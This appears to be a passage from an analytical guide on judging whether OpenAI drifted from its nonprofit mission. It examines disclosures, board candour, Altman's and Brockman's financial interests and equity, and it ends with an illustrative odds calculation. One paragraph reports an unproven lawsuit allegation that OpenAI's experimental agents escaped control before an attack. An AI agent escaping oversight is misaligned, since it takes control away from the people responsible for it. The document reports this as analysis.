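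The same month, OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with its models, and dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI described the rewrite as an effort to make the rules clearer. The Intercept noticed the missing words two days later. OpenAI then said it still banned customers from using its tools to develop weapons or harm people, but that some national security work fitted its mission. Within days, an OpenAI executive said the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity software.

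This second reason may be a good one, since better defences against hackers could protect many people. But OpenAI gave it only after a journalist asked, when the work had already begun. Clarity could not have been the whole reason for dropping the ban, because a clearer rule could have kept the ban. In June 2025 OpenAI won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

The non-disparagement terms are the worst case in the record. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, in an agreement whose existence they could not reveal. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to cancel shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents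 from April 2023 that included the power to cancel shares and bore his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading them closely. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise within a week of the first report.

The people best placed to say whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission were those who had left over that question, but until May 2024 these terms gave many of them a strong financial reason to say nothing. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a lack of complaints from former staff before that date.

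### The 2024 plan and the changes of 2025

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI was preparing a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December, ten months before any restructuring took effect, which gave critics time to organise against it. This counts as disclosure before the change. In October, however, OpenAI had accepted $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt if it did not convert, so it already had a strong financial reason to go ahead when the public debate began.

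Regulators may have known about the plan before the public did. In an October 2025 statement, the California Attorney General described investigating the original plan and its replacement for a year and a half. That puts the start around April 2024, about eight months before OpenAI published anything about the plan. Telling regulators first is reasonable, because they enforce the nonprofit's duties and can examine confidential documents. But it did not help donors or the public, who could respond only to what they knew.

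OpenAI handled the May 2025 reversal better. It announced the decision promptly and acknowledged that the attorneys general had played a part in it, though presenting the decision as entirely its own might have made it look more principled.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about AGI. Altman had assured the Senate that OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would now include models built after AGI. This was one of many partnership terms in the announcement, so a reader who didn't know the old terms could easily have missed the loss of the safeguard Altman had described. The companies also did not explain in the announcement why the public no longer needed that safeguard.

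### The board's complaint about candour

Until 2025, disclosure to the board mattered as much as disclosure to the public, because the nonprofit's directors were supposed to hold the company to its mission and could not assess changes they did not know about. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said his lack of candour had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities, but they gave no examples.

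Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. ChatGPT began OpenAI's turn to mass-market products, so on her account the directors heard about one of the most important changes in its history when the public did. In OpenAI's defence, it released ChatGPT as a free research preview using technology similar to what it already sold, and few people there expected a hit, so its managers may not have thought the release was a decision for the board.

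Sutskever, who was also on the board, testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and within days of Altman's dismissal he publicly regretted his part in it. He and Brockman had made a milder complaint in a September 2017 email to Altman, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*. They wrote that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, adding, "Your stated reasons have changed". Zilis recorded that Altman had in turn lost a lot of trust in them and found their messages inconsistent. Brockman evidently got over his doubts, because he resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman.

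OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the old board's dismissal of Altman. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The lawyers found that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. They also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

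That summary rules out some explanations for the dismissal but doesn't answer the directors' main complaint. Trust can break down because a chief executive misleads the board or because the board wrongly suspects him of doing so. OpenAI could help show which happened by publishing the full report with confidential details removed. For now, the testimony of two directors is fairly good evidence that the board lacked information it needed, but much weaker evidence that Altman withheld it on purpose.

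### Three tests of a justification

The assessor also has to test the reasons OpenAI gave, because an honest reason can still be a bad one. The reason OpenAI gave most often is that the mission needed more capital than the existing structure could raise.

**Did OpenAI state the reason before the benefit arrived?** People easily find principles that justify money they have already accepted. In 2019 OpenAI explained its need for capital in March, and Microsoft announced its investment in July. In 2024 the investment came first, in October, and the explanation followed in December. The later explanation could still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the money.

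**Did OpenAI consider alternatives?** In 2017 and 2018 it considered many. The founders discussed merging with the chip start-up Cerebras, becoming part of Tesla and selling digital tokens. OpenAI also reports that they tried for some months to raise enough in donations. This was a fair test of whether the nonprofit could manage, although a few months is short for a decision this large. In December 2024 OpenAI explained why it wanted ordinary shares, but not what it would lose by keeping nonprofit control. Five months later it chose to keep that control, and it still received SoftBank's full investment. An alternative OpenAI had passed over proved workable, at least once the attorneys general insisted on it.

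**Could the reason have turned out false?** OpenAI's stated need for capital is hard to test because the company has described it so differently over the years.

| Date | Who | What OpenAI was said to need |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever, in an email | About $18 million for more computers over the next year; less than $10 billion of hardware in total to build AGI |
| November 2017 | Brockman, in his journal | At most $150 million for 2018 |
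| December 2018 | Musk, in an email | Billions of dollars a year, immediately |
| March 2019 | OpenAI, in public | Billions of dollars in the coming years |
| May 2025 | Altman, in public | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's March 2024 post makes its need for money in 2017 sound more immediate than it was. OpenAI wrote that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The private figures from 2017 are lower, and Brockman noted that November that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The two accounts can be reconciled, because Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and a total of nearly $10 billion could have included some years that cost billions.

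AI did become far more expensive, and a company that learns its costs were higher should say so, so larger estimates do not show that the reason was a pretext. But if "enough" always means more than OpenAI has, no sum could show that the existing structure was sufficient. OpenAI would have made a testable claim if it had named an amount, a date, what the money would buy for the mission and why the existing structure couldn't raise it. For example, if it had announced in 2019 that it needed $5 billion by 2023 and that donors would give no more than $200 million, outsiders could later have checked how much it raised and spent, and whether anyone had offered money on better terms.

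A claim about how much money OpenAI needed can be tested against more accounts and emails, but these can't settle whether OpenAI's lead was worth what it gave up to gain it.

### When a plan may stay secret

Every organisation keeps some plans confidential. Announcing in July 2017 that OpenAI would become a for-profit would have unsettled its staff and donors over a deal that fell apart in two months. Early publicity can also weaken a company in negotiations and invite lawsuits over ideas it never carries out. The 20-month delay before the 2019 announcement therefore counts only slightly against OpenAI, and mostly because it accepted donations in that time.

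Confidentiality is a much weaker excuse for not disclosing a change once it is in force. Departing employees were already losing their freedom to speak, and customers could already use OpenAI's models in ways that its rules had forbidden a week earlier. The assessor can ask whether someone relying on the old arrangement would have acted differently if they had known about the new one. A researcher deciding whether to join OpenAI might well have declined if they had known what it would ask of them when they left.

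OpenAI can disclose a change openly and still depart from its mission. A children's charity could announce that it will spend its money on golf courses and give full, honest reasons. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with no say over AGI, even though OpenAI explained the plan at length. Conversely, a change that OpenAI mentioned only under pressure may be harmless, as some of its national security work may be.

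The assessor should use the disclosure record to decide how much to rely on OpenAI's explanations. Private documents support the reason OpenAI gave for creating the 2019 company, so the assessor can accept that the reason was sincere and then ask whether it was good enough. OpenAI explained the four changes that journalists found late or not at all, so any explanation it gave for them needs support from another source before it counts in OpenAI's favour.

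### The annual report on the mission

The restructuring agreements require an annual public report, whereas Delaware ordinarily requires a public benefit corporation to report on its purpose only every two years, and only to its shareholders. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due about the end of October 2026.

OpenAI had not published the report by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. It is unclear whether it has done so since, so the report cannot yet count for or against OpenAI. If the report is late, OpenAI has broken a specific promise to two attorneys general, though a short delay would be only weak evidence of drift.

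Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include the contract wording that defines "safety and security" decisions, the dates and reasons for each delay the Safety and Security Committee requested, and an account of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. It also asks for the report to explain how directors who serve on both boards handled conflicts between their duties, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive a share offering. It asks for figures on the staff and money supporting the committee, because a general description could not show whether that support was growing.

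Anthropic's report for the same year, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Setting out goals in advance makes it harder for a company to redefine success later. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, wrote the closing commentary. But the foreword also includes a story about a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet* with Claude's help, and such stories are no better evidence that a company is faithful to its mission than OpenAI's user numbers are.

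OpenAI has recently disclosed more about its failures. After the Hugging Face attack, it reported several other safety incidents itself. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, acknowledges this but complains that OpenAI reported them only after the attack. In the November lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The allegation is unproven, but it is a reason for the annual report to include records that outsiders can check. OpenAI could start with a dated list of every change it made during the year to its safety policies, usage rules and investors' rights, with the reason for each and the alternatives it rejected.

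## Check who gained personally

When the people who choose a change also make money from it, they may have chosen it for the money. OpenAI's leaders say they set up a for-profit company because the mission needed capital. Some of them became extremely rich through that company, and people who only wanted to be rich would have set it up too.

But a decision that is faithful to the mission can also enrich the people who make it. A surgeon who recommends an operation usually earns a fee for it, and many of her patients do need the operation. Her fee is a good reason to ask a second doctor who earns nothing either way, but it isn't evidence that the operation is unnecessary. An assessor should likewise treat personal gain at OpenAI as a reason to look for independent support for a decision.

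### Four questions to ask in order

1. Who made the decision, or had real influence over it?
2. What did each of them stand to gain from this option over the alternatives?
3. Did people without a stake approve it?
4. Did the people who gained disclose it, and when?

The order saves work, because the wealth of someone who had no influence over a decision can't explain it.

A decision's financial value to a shareholder is the difference it makes to the value of her shares, which is rarely their full value. Suppose an executive's shares would be worth $500 million under a company's old structure and $600 million under a new one. Her financial incentive to choose the new structure over the old one is $100 million, not the full $600 million. If a critic thinks the company should have chosen a third structure, under which her shares would have been worth $590 million, her incentive to reject the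 critic's plan was only $10 million. As with sacrifices of revenue, the figures should be what she expected at the time.

### What tax law and OpenAI's 2019 rule require

US tax law has three rules against private gain from charities. One of them, the rule against private inurement, forbids a charity from passing any of its net earnings to insiders, such as founders and directors, except as fair payment for something they provide. Any amount breaks the rule, and the Internal Revenue Service can revoke the charity's tax exemption for it.

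The rule on private benefit covers outsiders too. Under the regulation Jones quotes, a charity must serve "a public rather than a private interest". It may still benefit private people incidentally. For example, a charity that cleans up a lake also benefits the owners of lakeside houses.

The excess-benefit rule, which dates from 1996, penalises insiders whom a charity overpays. If a charity pays its director $1 million for work worth $700,000, the director must return the $300,000 excess with interest and owes a 25% tax on it, or $75,000. A director who doesn't return the excess in time owes another 200%, or $600,000. If people with no conflict of interest approved the payment in advance, checked what comparable organisations pay and recorded their reasons at the time, the payment is presumed reasonable unless there is evidence otherwise.

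These rules mostly concern price. An insider who provides fair value breaks none of them, even if he pushed the charity into the deal for his own benefit. No authority has publicly found that OpenAI's leaders broke them, but compliance would not rule out self-interest. According to Jones, the 1998 tax ruling that lets charities share profits with investors requires a charity to show only that the arrangement would "better serve" the public, not that it is indispensable.

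OpenAI's 2019 rule allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes and barred those directors from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including votes on payouts to investors and employees. The rule was stricter in one way, because it settled who could vote before any particular deal came up.

However, the rule covered only stakes in OpenAI's own company. A director could own a large part of one of OpenAI's suppliers and still count as having no stake, which is the main issue in Altman's case.

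### Altman's missing equity

Altman has never held shares in OpenAI directly. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in it. He does have a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, which was an early investor in OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that interest on its website in 2023.

Altman came closest to a direct stake in September 2024. In a story that Jones cites, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to end the nonprofit's control and that Altman would receive equity. Bloomberg put the possible grant at 7%, worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing. Taylor, the chair, confirmed that the board had discussed whether to give Altman equity but said it had not discussed figures or made a decision. Altman told staff there were no plans for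 a giant stake.

Altman never received the grant, and he got no shares in the recapitalisation, so the grant can't explain OpenAI's current structure. But the prospect of it could have influenced his support for the abandoned plan, because for part of 2024 he had reason to think a conversion might bring him billions of dollars.

In the Vanity Fair interview of October 2026, Altman said he had been wrong to go without shares. Dina reports that he called the choice "this big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. He said he used to be very motivated by money but no longer wants more possessions. Asked whether he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to leave a mark and have the most interesting and impactful job in the world. That admission did him no obvious good, so it is more believable than a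 claim to want nothing would have been.

Toner, the former director, said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. OpenAI replied that his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement from which he earned nothing. It transferred the fund to another manager that year. If he earned nothing, he concealed no gain, but directors who were relying on him to be independent should still have known about his ownership.

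### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The table lists the five holdings for which Reuters reported a value.

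| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | $1.7 billion | Agreement in 2024 on future energy supply |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Payment services |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | None; more than $600 million in March 2024 | Content deal in May 2024 |

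Helion raises the most serious questions. Altman owns about a third of it and chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026, when he stepped down so that Helion and OpenAI could explore a larger deal. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to consider working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He also said he was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what this meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", as GeekWire reported from the trial.

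So Altman stayed out of the final vote but not out of the earlier stage, when someone has to persuade a busy board to consider a speculative supplier and a chief executive's recommendation can matter a great deal. Altman also said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, so he was looking for energy for OpenAI while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

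OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, and Altman said the 2024 agreement only gave OpenAI an opportunity to do so later. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant starting in 2028, which suggests that a buyer without Altman's personal stake can also see value in buying from Helion. But Microsoft is also OpenAI's partner, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

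A reported proposal to buy part of Helion is harder to defend. On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. Its letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued the company at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some staff reportedly avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared a court might read their messages.

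As a buyer, OpenAI stood to gain from a low price for Helion, while Altman, who already owned part of the company, stood to gain from a high one. At a valuation of $35 billion, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion, while at the earlier valuation of $5.4 billion it would have bought more than 8%. Altman's stake would have risen on paper from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion. OpenAI could therefore rely very little on his judgement of the price. This does not show that he proposed the deal to increase the value of his stake, since he has believed in fusion for years and put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021.

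OpenAI did not make the investment. According to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language article that relays American press reports, Altman dropped the idea after strong objections inside the company. According to the same article, Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, put money into Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which raised the value of Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion. If the account of the objections is right, OpenAI's staff stopped an investment that its formal rules might have allowed.

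Altman also helped negotiate the Reddit deal, which GeekWire puts at $200 million. Reddit's shares rose by about 10% when the companies announced it, which would add about $60 million to a $600 million holding. Altman testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background best, and that other people were in the room. The board approved the final terms. Altman called this arrangement a "standard corporate recusal", but recusal ordinarily means staying out of the negotiation.

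Altman's conflict of interest over Cerebras, by contrast, explains almost nothing. If his $3.2 million stake rose sixfold in value, he would gain about $16 million, which is tiny next to the $4 billion Forbes estimates he is worth. The size of a contract is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it might tempt an executive.

OpenAI has handled at least one of these conflicts more openly. When it bought Software Applications, another company on Molo's list, in October 2025, it disclosed in the announcement that a fund associated with Altman had invested in it. OpenAI also named the two other executives who had led the purchase and said independent board committees had approved it. Readers could answer most of the four questions on the day of the deal. For Helion and Reddit, the public had to wait for a trial to learn what Altman's recusal involved.

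The people pursuing Altman are not neutral. The ten attorneys general who asked the US securities regulator to examine his conduct are all Republicans, as is the chairman who signed the House committee's letter, and Musk owns a competing AI company. Their motives don't affect the values of the holdings, which come from a document shown in court. But their motives are a reason to be careful with words such as "self-dealing", and no court has found that Altman did anything of the kind.

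### Brockman's stake and journal

Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May 2026 that his OpenAI shares were worth nearly $30 billion. He had not put any of his own money into the company, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its valuation of $852 billion.

He proposed a for-profit company to Musk in 2017 and was a director when OpenAI created one in 2019, so he clearly influenced the decision. He also stood to gain from it, since a pure nonprofit could have paid him only a salary.

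During the September 2017 negotiations, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). In another entry that year, he wrote with some enthusiasm about founders making money from a for-profit.

These entries are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but weaker evidence that this decided the matter. In November he ranked a well-funded nonprofit above leaving to found a start-up, even though the start-up would have given him shares. Most likely he wanted both wealth for himself and capital for OpenAI, and the same structure offered both. If so, nobody can say what he would have done if the two had conflicted.

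Brockman said he took no part in the board vote that awarded him his equity, according to The Slop, a minor news site partly relaying NBC News. That formally answers the third question, but it would count for more if OpenAI published who voted, what they thought the stake was worth and how they decided the amount was fair.

The public learned the value of his stake only when Musk's lawyer asked about it in court, seven years after the company was created. OpenAI could not have announced the $30 billion figure in 2019, but it could have published his percentage.

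The trial also revealed a financial tie between the two executives. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages his personal investments, then worth $10 million. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) quotes an email in which Musk's financial manager, Jared Birchall, warned that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks, so Musk knew about the arrangement at the time. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know that he "would say it quite like that".

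The gift is a reason to doubt whether Brockman could act as an independent check on Altman. He also owned shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying it, and he has a stake in Helion. An assessor who counted only OpenAI shares would miss the gift and both investments.

Molo argued that if Brockman had wanted $1 billion, he could have given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked whether Brockman was "morally bankrupt", a phrase from Brockman's own journal, for obtaining such a stake after not donating $100,000 to OpenAI. Brockman replied that he had earned it through "blood, sweat, and tears", according to askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. But his generosity in 2026 has little bearing on his reasons in 2017. The $30 billion figure also doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid him, because the excess-benefit rule would compare his work with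 the value of the stake when he received it, and OpenAI has not disclosed that value.

### Employee share sales

OpenAI's staff have made money mainly through share sales the company organised. The February 2024 sale was at nearly three times the previous year's valuation. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors had considered revaluing the shares at zero after the board dismissed Altman. Employees who signed the letter demanding his return therefore had a lot of money at stake.

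In October 2025, weeks before the recapitalisation, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The sale was worth about 160 times what the nonprofit gave in grants that year.

Most of the sellers had no vote on OpenAI's structure, so their gain is weak evidence of why the board chose it. But as a group they had overturned a board decision in 2023, so their incentives matter whenever a decision could lower the share price.

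### Directors whose companies are customers

OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the company in July 2026. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the bank BNY. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Taylor, the chair, also runs Sierra, which sells AI agents to businesses.

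Customers want OpenAI to charge lower prices than its shareholders would like. But their interests may align on safety, because a bank that plans its services around OpenAI's next model also loses if the Safety and Security Committee delays that model. The effect is probably small for a large bank that can buy from several AI companies. It would be larger for a start-up that depended on OpenAI's models. Directors who run big businesses also bring experience that OpenAI needs.

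The restructuring agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. The company complies under a narrow definition, since Altman is the only director who works for it. Not For Private Gain considers most of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business, as customers or through holdings in the industry. The campaign wrote in September that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed who sits on the committees of independent directors that the agreements require. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Vélez and Vince would vote on a contract with their own banks.

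The four questions give a mixed result for the recapitalisation. The decision was made by OpenAI's board, which Brockman had left in November 2023. Staff and investors stood to gain from the end of the profit caps, while Altman gained nothing directly. OpenAI had said that its independent directors, who made up most of the board, held no equity, although some had business interests in AI. OpenAI disclosed how much of the company each group would own but not what individual executives held.

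### The Foundation's $167 billion

OpenAI's leaders can answer that the charity gained more than any of them did. According to Quartz (2026), the Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than five times Brockman's stake, and about $200 billion by May 2026. The New York Times report quoted by Slashdot ranks the Foundation as the largest US charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Brockman, who called it the "most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history", testified that donors had given it less than $150 million in total, so its holding is worth more than 1,100 times what they gave.

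This is a strong reply to the claim that insiders emptied the charity, but a weaker one to the suspicion that they acted for their own benefit, because the Foundation and the insiders own shares in the same company. Actions that raised the value of Brockman's shares would have raised the value of the Foundation's too.

Motives are easier to see in how OpenAI divided the shares, because a larger stake for one party left less for the others. Employees together hold about as much of the company as the Foundation does. Whether that is fair depends on how much the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps was worth.

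The Foundation's holding benefits the public only when the Foundation spends it or uses its votes. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.6% of what it held at the end of 2025. A private foundation would have to spend about 5%, or more than $8 billion. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, and much of its wealth is in shares it can't sell quickly, so slow spending in the first year isn't evidence that anyone diverted the money.

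### Does Altman's lack of equity show good faith?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI.
2. He therefore gains nothing personally from its commercial decisions.
3. Someone who gains nothing will decide according to the mission.

Altman has no stake in OpenAI apart from a small interest through Y Combinator, but he can still gain personally. His other companies can benefit from OpenAI's contracts, and his power and reputation grow with OpenAI. He might also receive shares in future, since the board has discussed giving him some once before.

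Altman's outside holdings could distort his judgement more than OpenAI shares would. A shareholder loses when OpenAI overpays a supplier, but someone who owns a third of the supplier and none of OpenAI gains. Helion also becomes more valuable as AI companies need more electricity, which gives him a reason to favour building very large data centres even if they never earn OpenAI a profit.

The third premise also fails, because people without a financial interest can still misjudge what a mission requires or care more about winning than about who benefits.

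Altman did not personally profit from the removal of the caps as Brockman and other shareholders could. A 7% stake would have been worth about $35 billion at the time of the recapitalisation, and a chief executive interested only in money would have pressed hard for it. But the lack of a stake doesn't prove that he had other motives, because a large grant would have given Musk's lawyers and two attorneys general a strong argument against the deal.

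### Does staff equity show bad faith?

Critics are right that shares give employees a reason to prefer profit and risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that people who earn only a salary want a stable employer, while those with shares may accept more risk for a chance at a much larger payout.

The argument also depends on the premise that OpenAI had no good reason to hand out shares, which is weak. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to compete with Google on salary alone, and it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Start-ups pay in shares because they have little else to offer. The competition has since intensified, and in June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If AI researchers won't join without equity, even a laboratory devoted entirely to benefiting humanity would have to offer it.

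The need to recruit doesn't justify every form of equity, however. The chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it controls people's pay, and that some harms would appear only long after a typical three-year award had paid out. Such a scheme would therefore need careful design, but OpenAI could have tried one for harms that appear quickly, such as security failures.

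Owning shares also doesn't determine how people behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected that to mean losing shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The case for equity was much stronger in 2019 than in 2025. In 2019 OpenAI had to persuade researchers to join a small laboratory with no products, and it offered them capped stakes. By October 2025 it had been hiring successfully on those terms for six years, and investors were buying its employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion, though those investors probably expected the caps to be removed. Removing the caps from stakes that employees already owned could not help recruit those employees, but it may have helped keep them, since competitors offered uncapped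 shares. OpenAI could support that explanation by publishing how many people turned down its offers or left because of the caps.

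## Combine the criteria into a judgement

The four criteria lead to different conclusions about OpenAI. Its official mission has kept the Charter's wording, and it has given up some speed but little revenue. It announced its largest changes, but journalists uncovered several smaller ones that it hadn't announced. Some of its leaders became very rich. An assessor who wants a single judgement needs a rule for combining these findings, and should choose it before seeing which verdict it produces.

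### Three possible rules

One rule counts only a change of purpose as drift. Under this rule, OpenAI has adapted if it still serves its founding purpose, however secretive or wealthy its leaders are, and has drifted if it doesn't, even if it is open about the change. The rule follows from the working definition of drift as movement away from the purpose. It also stops an organisation from offsetting a serious departure with good conduct elsewhere.

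Nobody can observe OpenAI's end directly. A company can keep a mission statement on its website and stop acting on it, so an assessor who checks only the wording will clear almost any organisation that words its statement carefully. To find out which end OpenAI serves, the assessor has to look at what the company gave up, what it concealed and who profited, which are the criteria the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

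Weighing all four criteria together helps because a poor result on any one can have an innocent explanation. Faithful companies also pay their staff in shares and sometimes announce things late. A change is harder to explain innocently if it enriched the people who chose it, came to light only when a journalist asked, and required no sacrifice from the business. But an assessor who simply adds up points will give an organisation credit for openly abandoning its purpose, so sacrifice, disclosure and personal gain should count only as evidence about whether the purpose changed.

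The last option is to judge each change separately. This suits a mixed record like OpenAI's and is the most useful rule for anyone who has to act, because an attorney general can challenge a particular contract term but can do little about "drift". However, the result depends on how the assessor divides the record. OpenAI presented the recapitalisation as one change, while a critic could count the end of the caps, the directors' new duties and Microsoft's rights to AGI as three. This rule also misses changes that nobody decided on, such as a gradual shift of attention from research to products.

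The best procedure uses all the rules together. The assessor asks whether a change serves the end, using the other three criteria as evidence. The assessor does this for each change and then for all the changes together, because a series of acceptable changes can have an unacceptable result.

### When every step passes and the path fails

Suppose a charity runs a hospital with 100 free beds for people who cannot pay, and the building needs repairs. The trustees could sell a wing and keep 70 free beds without debt. They borrow instead, expecting to keep all 100. The table follows the hospital through four decisions.

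| Decision | Free beds expected | Free beds under the best alternative at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow to repair the building | 100 | 70 |
| Give 25 beds to paying patients when repairs cost too much | 75 | 60 |
| Accept a lender's demand that half the beds earn money | 50 | 40 |
| Give 20 more beds to paying patients to match a rival's wages | 30 | 20 |

Each decision leaves more free beds than its alternative, so each counts as adaptation. But the hospital ends up with 30 free beds when it could have had 70. The loan created the pressure that made the later decisions reasonable.

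The trustees may not deserve blame, since they might have been unable to foresee the cost of the repairs. But they could have known that a lender would gain influence over later decisions. An assessor should therefore check whether each step made the next one harder to refuse.

OpenAI's 2019 funding terms put the mission before investors' returns, so they did little to force a later change, but the October 2024 terms made it very expensive not to restructure. To judge how OpenAI reached that position, an assessor has to ask what would have happened if it had raised less money on less restrictive terms.

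Whether the new structure looks like progress or loss also depends on the starting point. In the November 2025 comparison by Not For Private Gain, it is better than the December 2024 plan on six of eight features, but weaker than the 2019 structure on three of the most important, including the nonprofit's control. The 2019 structure is the right starting point for judging the path as a whole, because OpenAI never put the December plan into effect.

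According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Companies often reorganise, so one closure shows little. The four together would be strong evidence of mission drift if the total staff and computing power for safety work had fallen relative to the size of the business, but the number of closures doesn't show whether they had.

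### A worked example in odds

An assessor can use odds to combine the evidence while keeping each judgement visible. The odds compare the claim that OpenAI's changes between 2019 and 2025, taken together, moved it away from its purpose with the alternative that they served that purpose at least as well as its other options would have. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates of how likely it is that OpenAI drifted.

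Final odds of drift = starting odds × ends × sacrifice × disclosure × gain

Each factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if OpenAI drifted than if it adapted. A factor of 2 means twice as likely. A factor of 1 means the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, and a factor below 1 favours adaptation. The percentages in the table are one way to arrive at each factor.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it after drift | Chance of seeing it after adaptation | Factor | Odds of drift so far |
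|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| Ends | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Sacrifice | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Disclosure | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Personal gain | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 3.6 to 1 |

Odds of 3.6 to 1 mean 3.6 chances of drift for every chance of adaptation, so the probability of drift is 3.6 ÷ 4.6, or about 78%.

Someone might choose 1.5 for ends because the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI while the mission's wording survived. The 0.8 for sacrifice gives OpenAI modest credit for delaying models, reduced by its reported failure to give the superalignment team the promised computing power. Disclosure gets the largest factor because of what journalists found, especially the terms that kept former staff quiet. The factor for gain is smaller because staff paid in shares could also have become rich at a company that kept to its mission.

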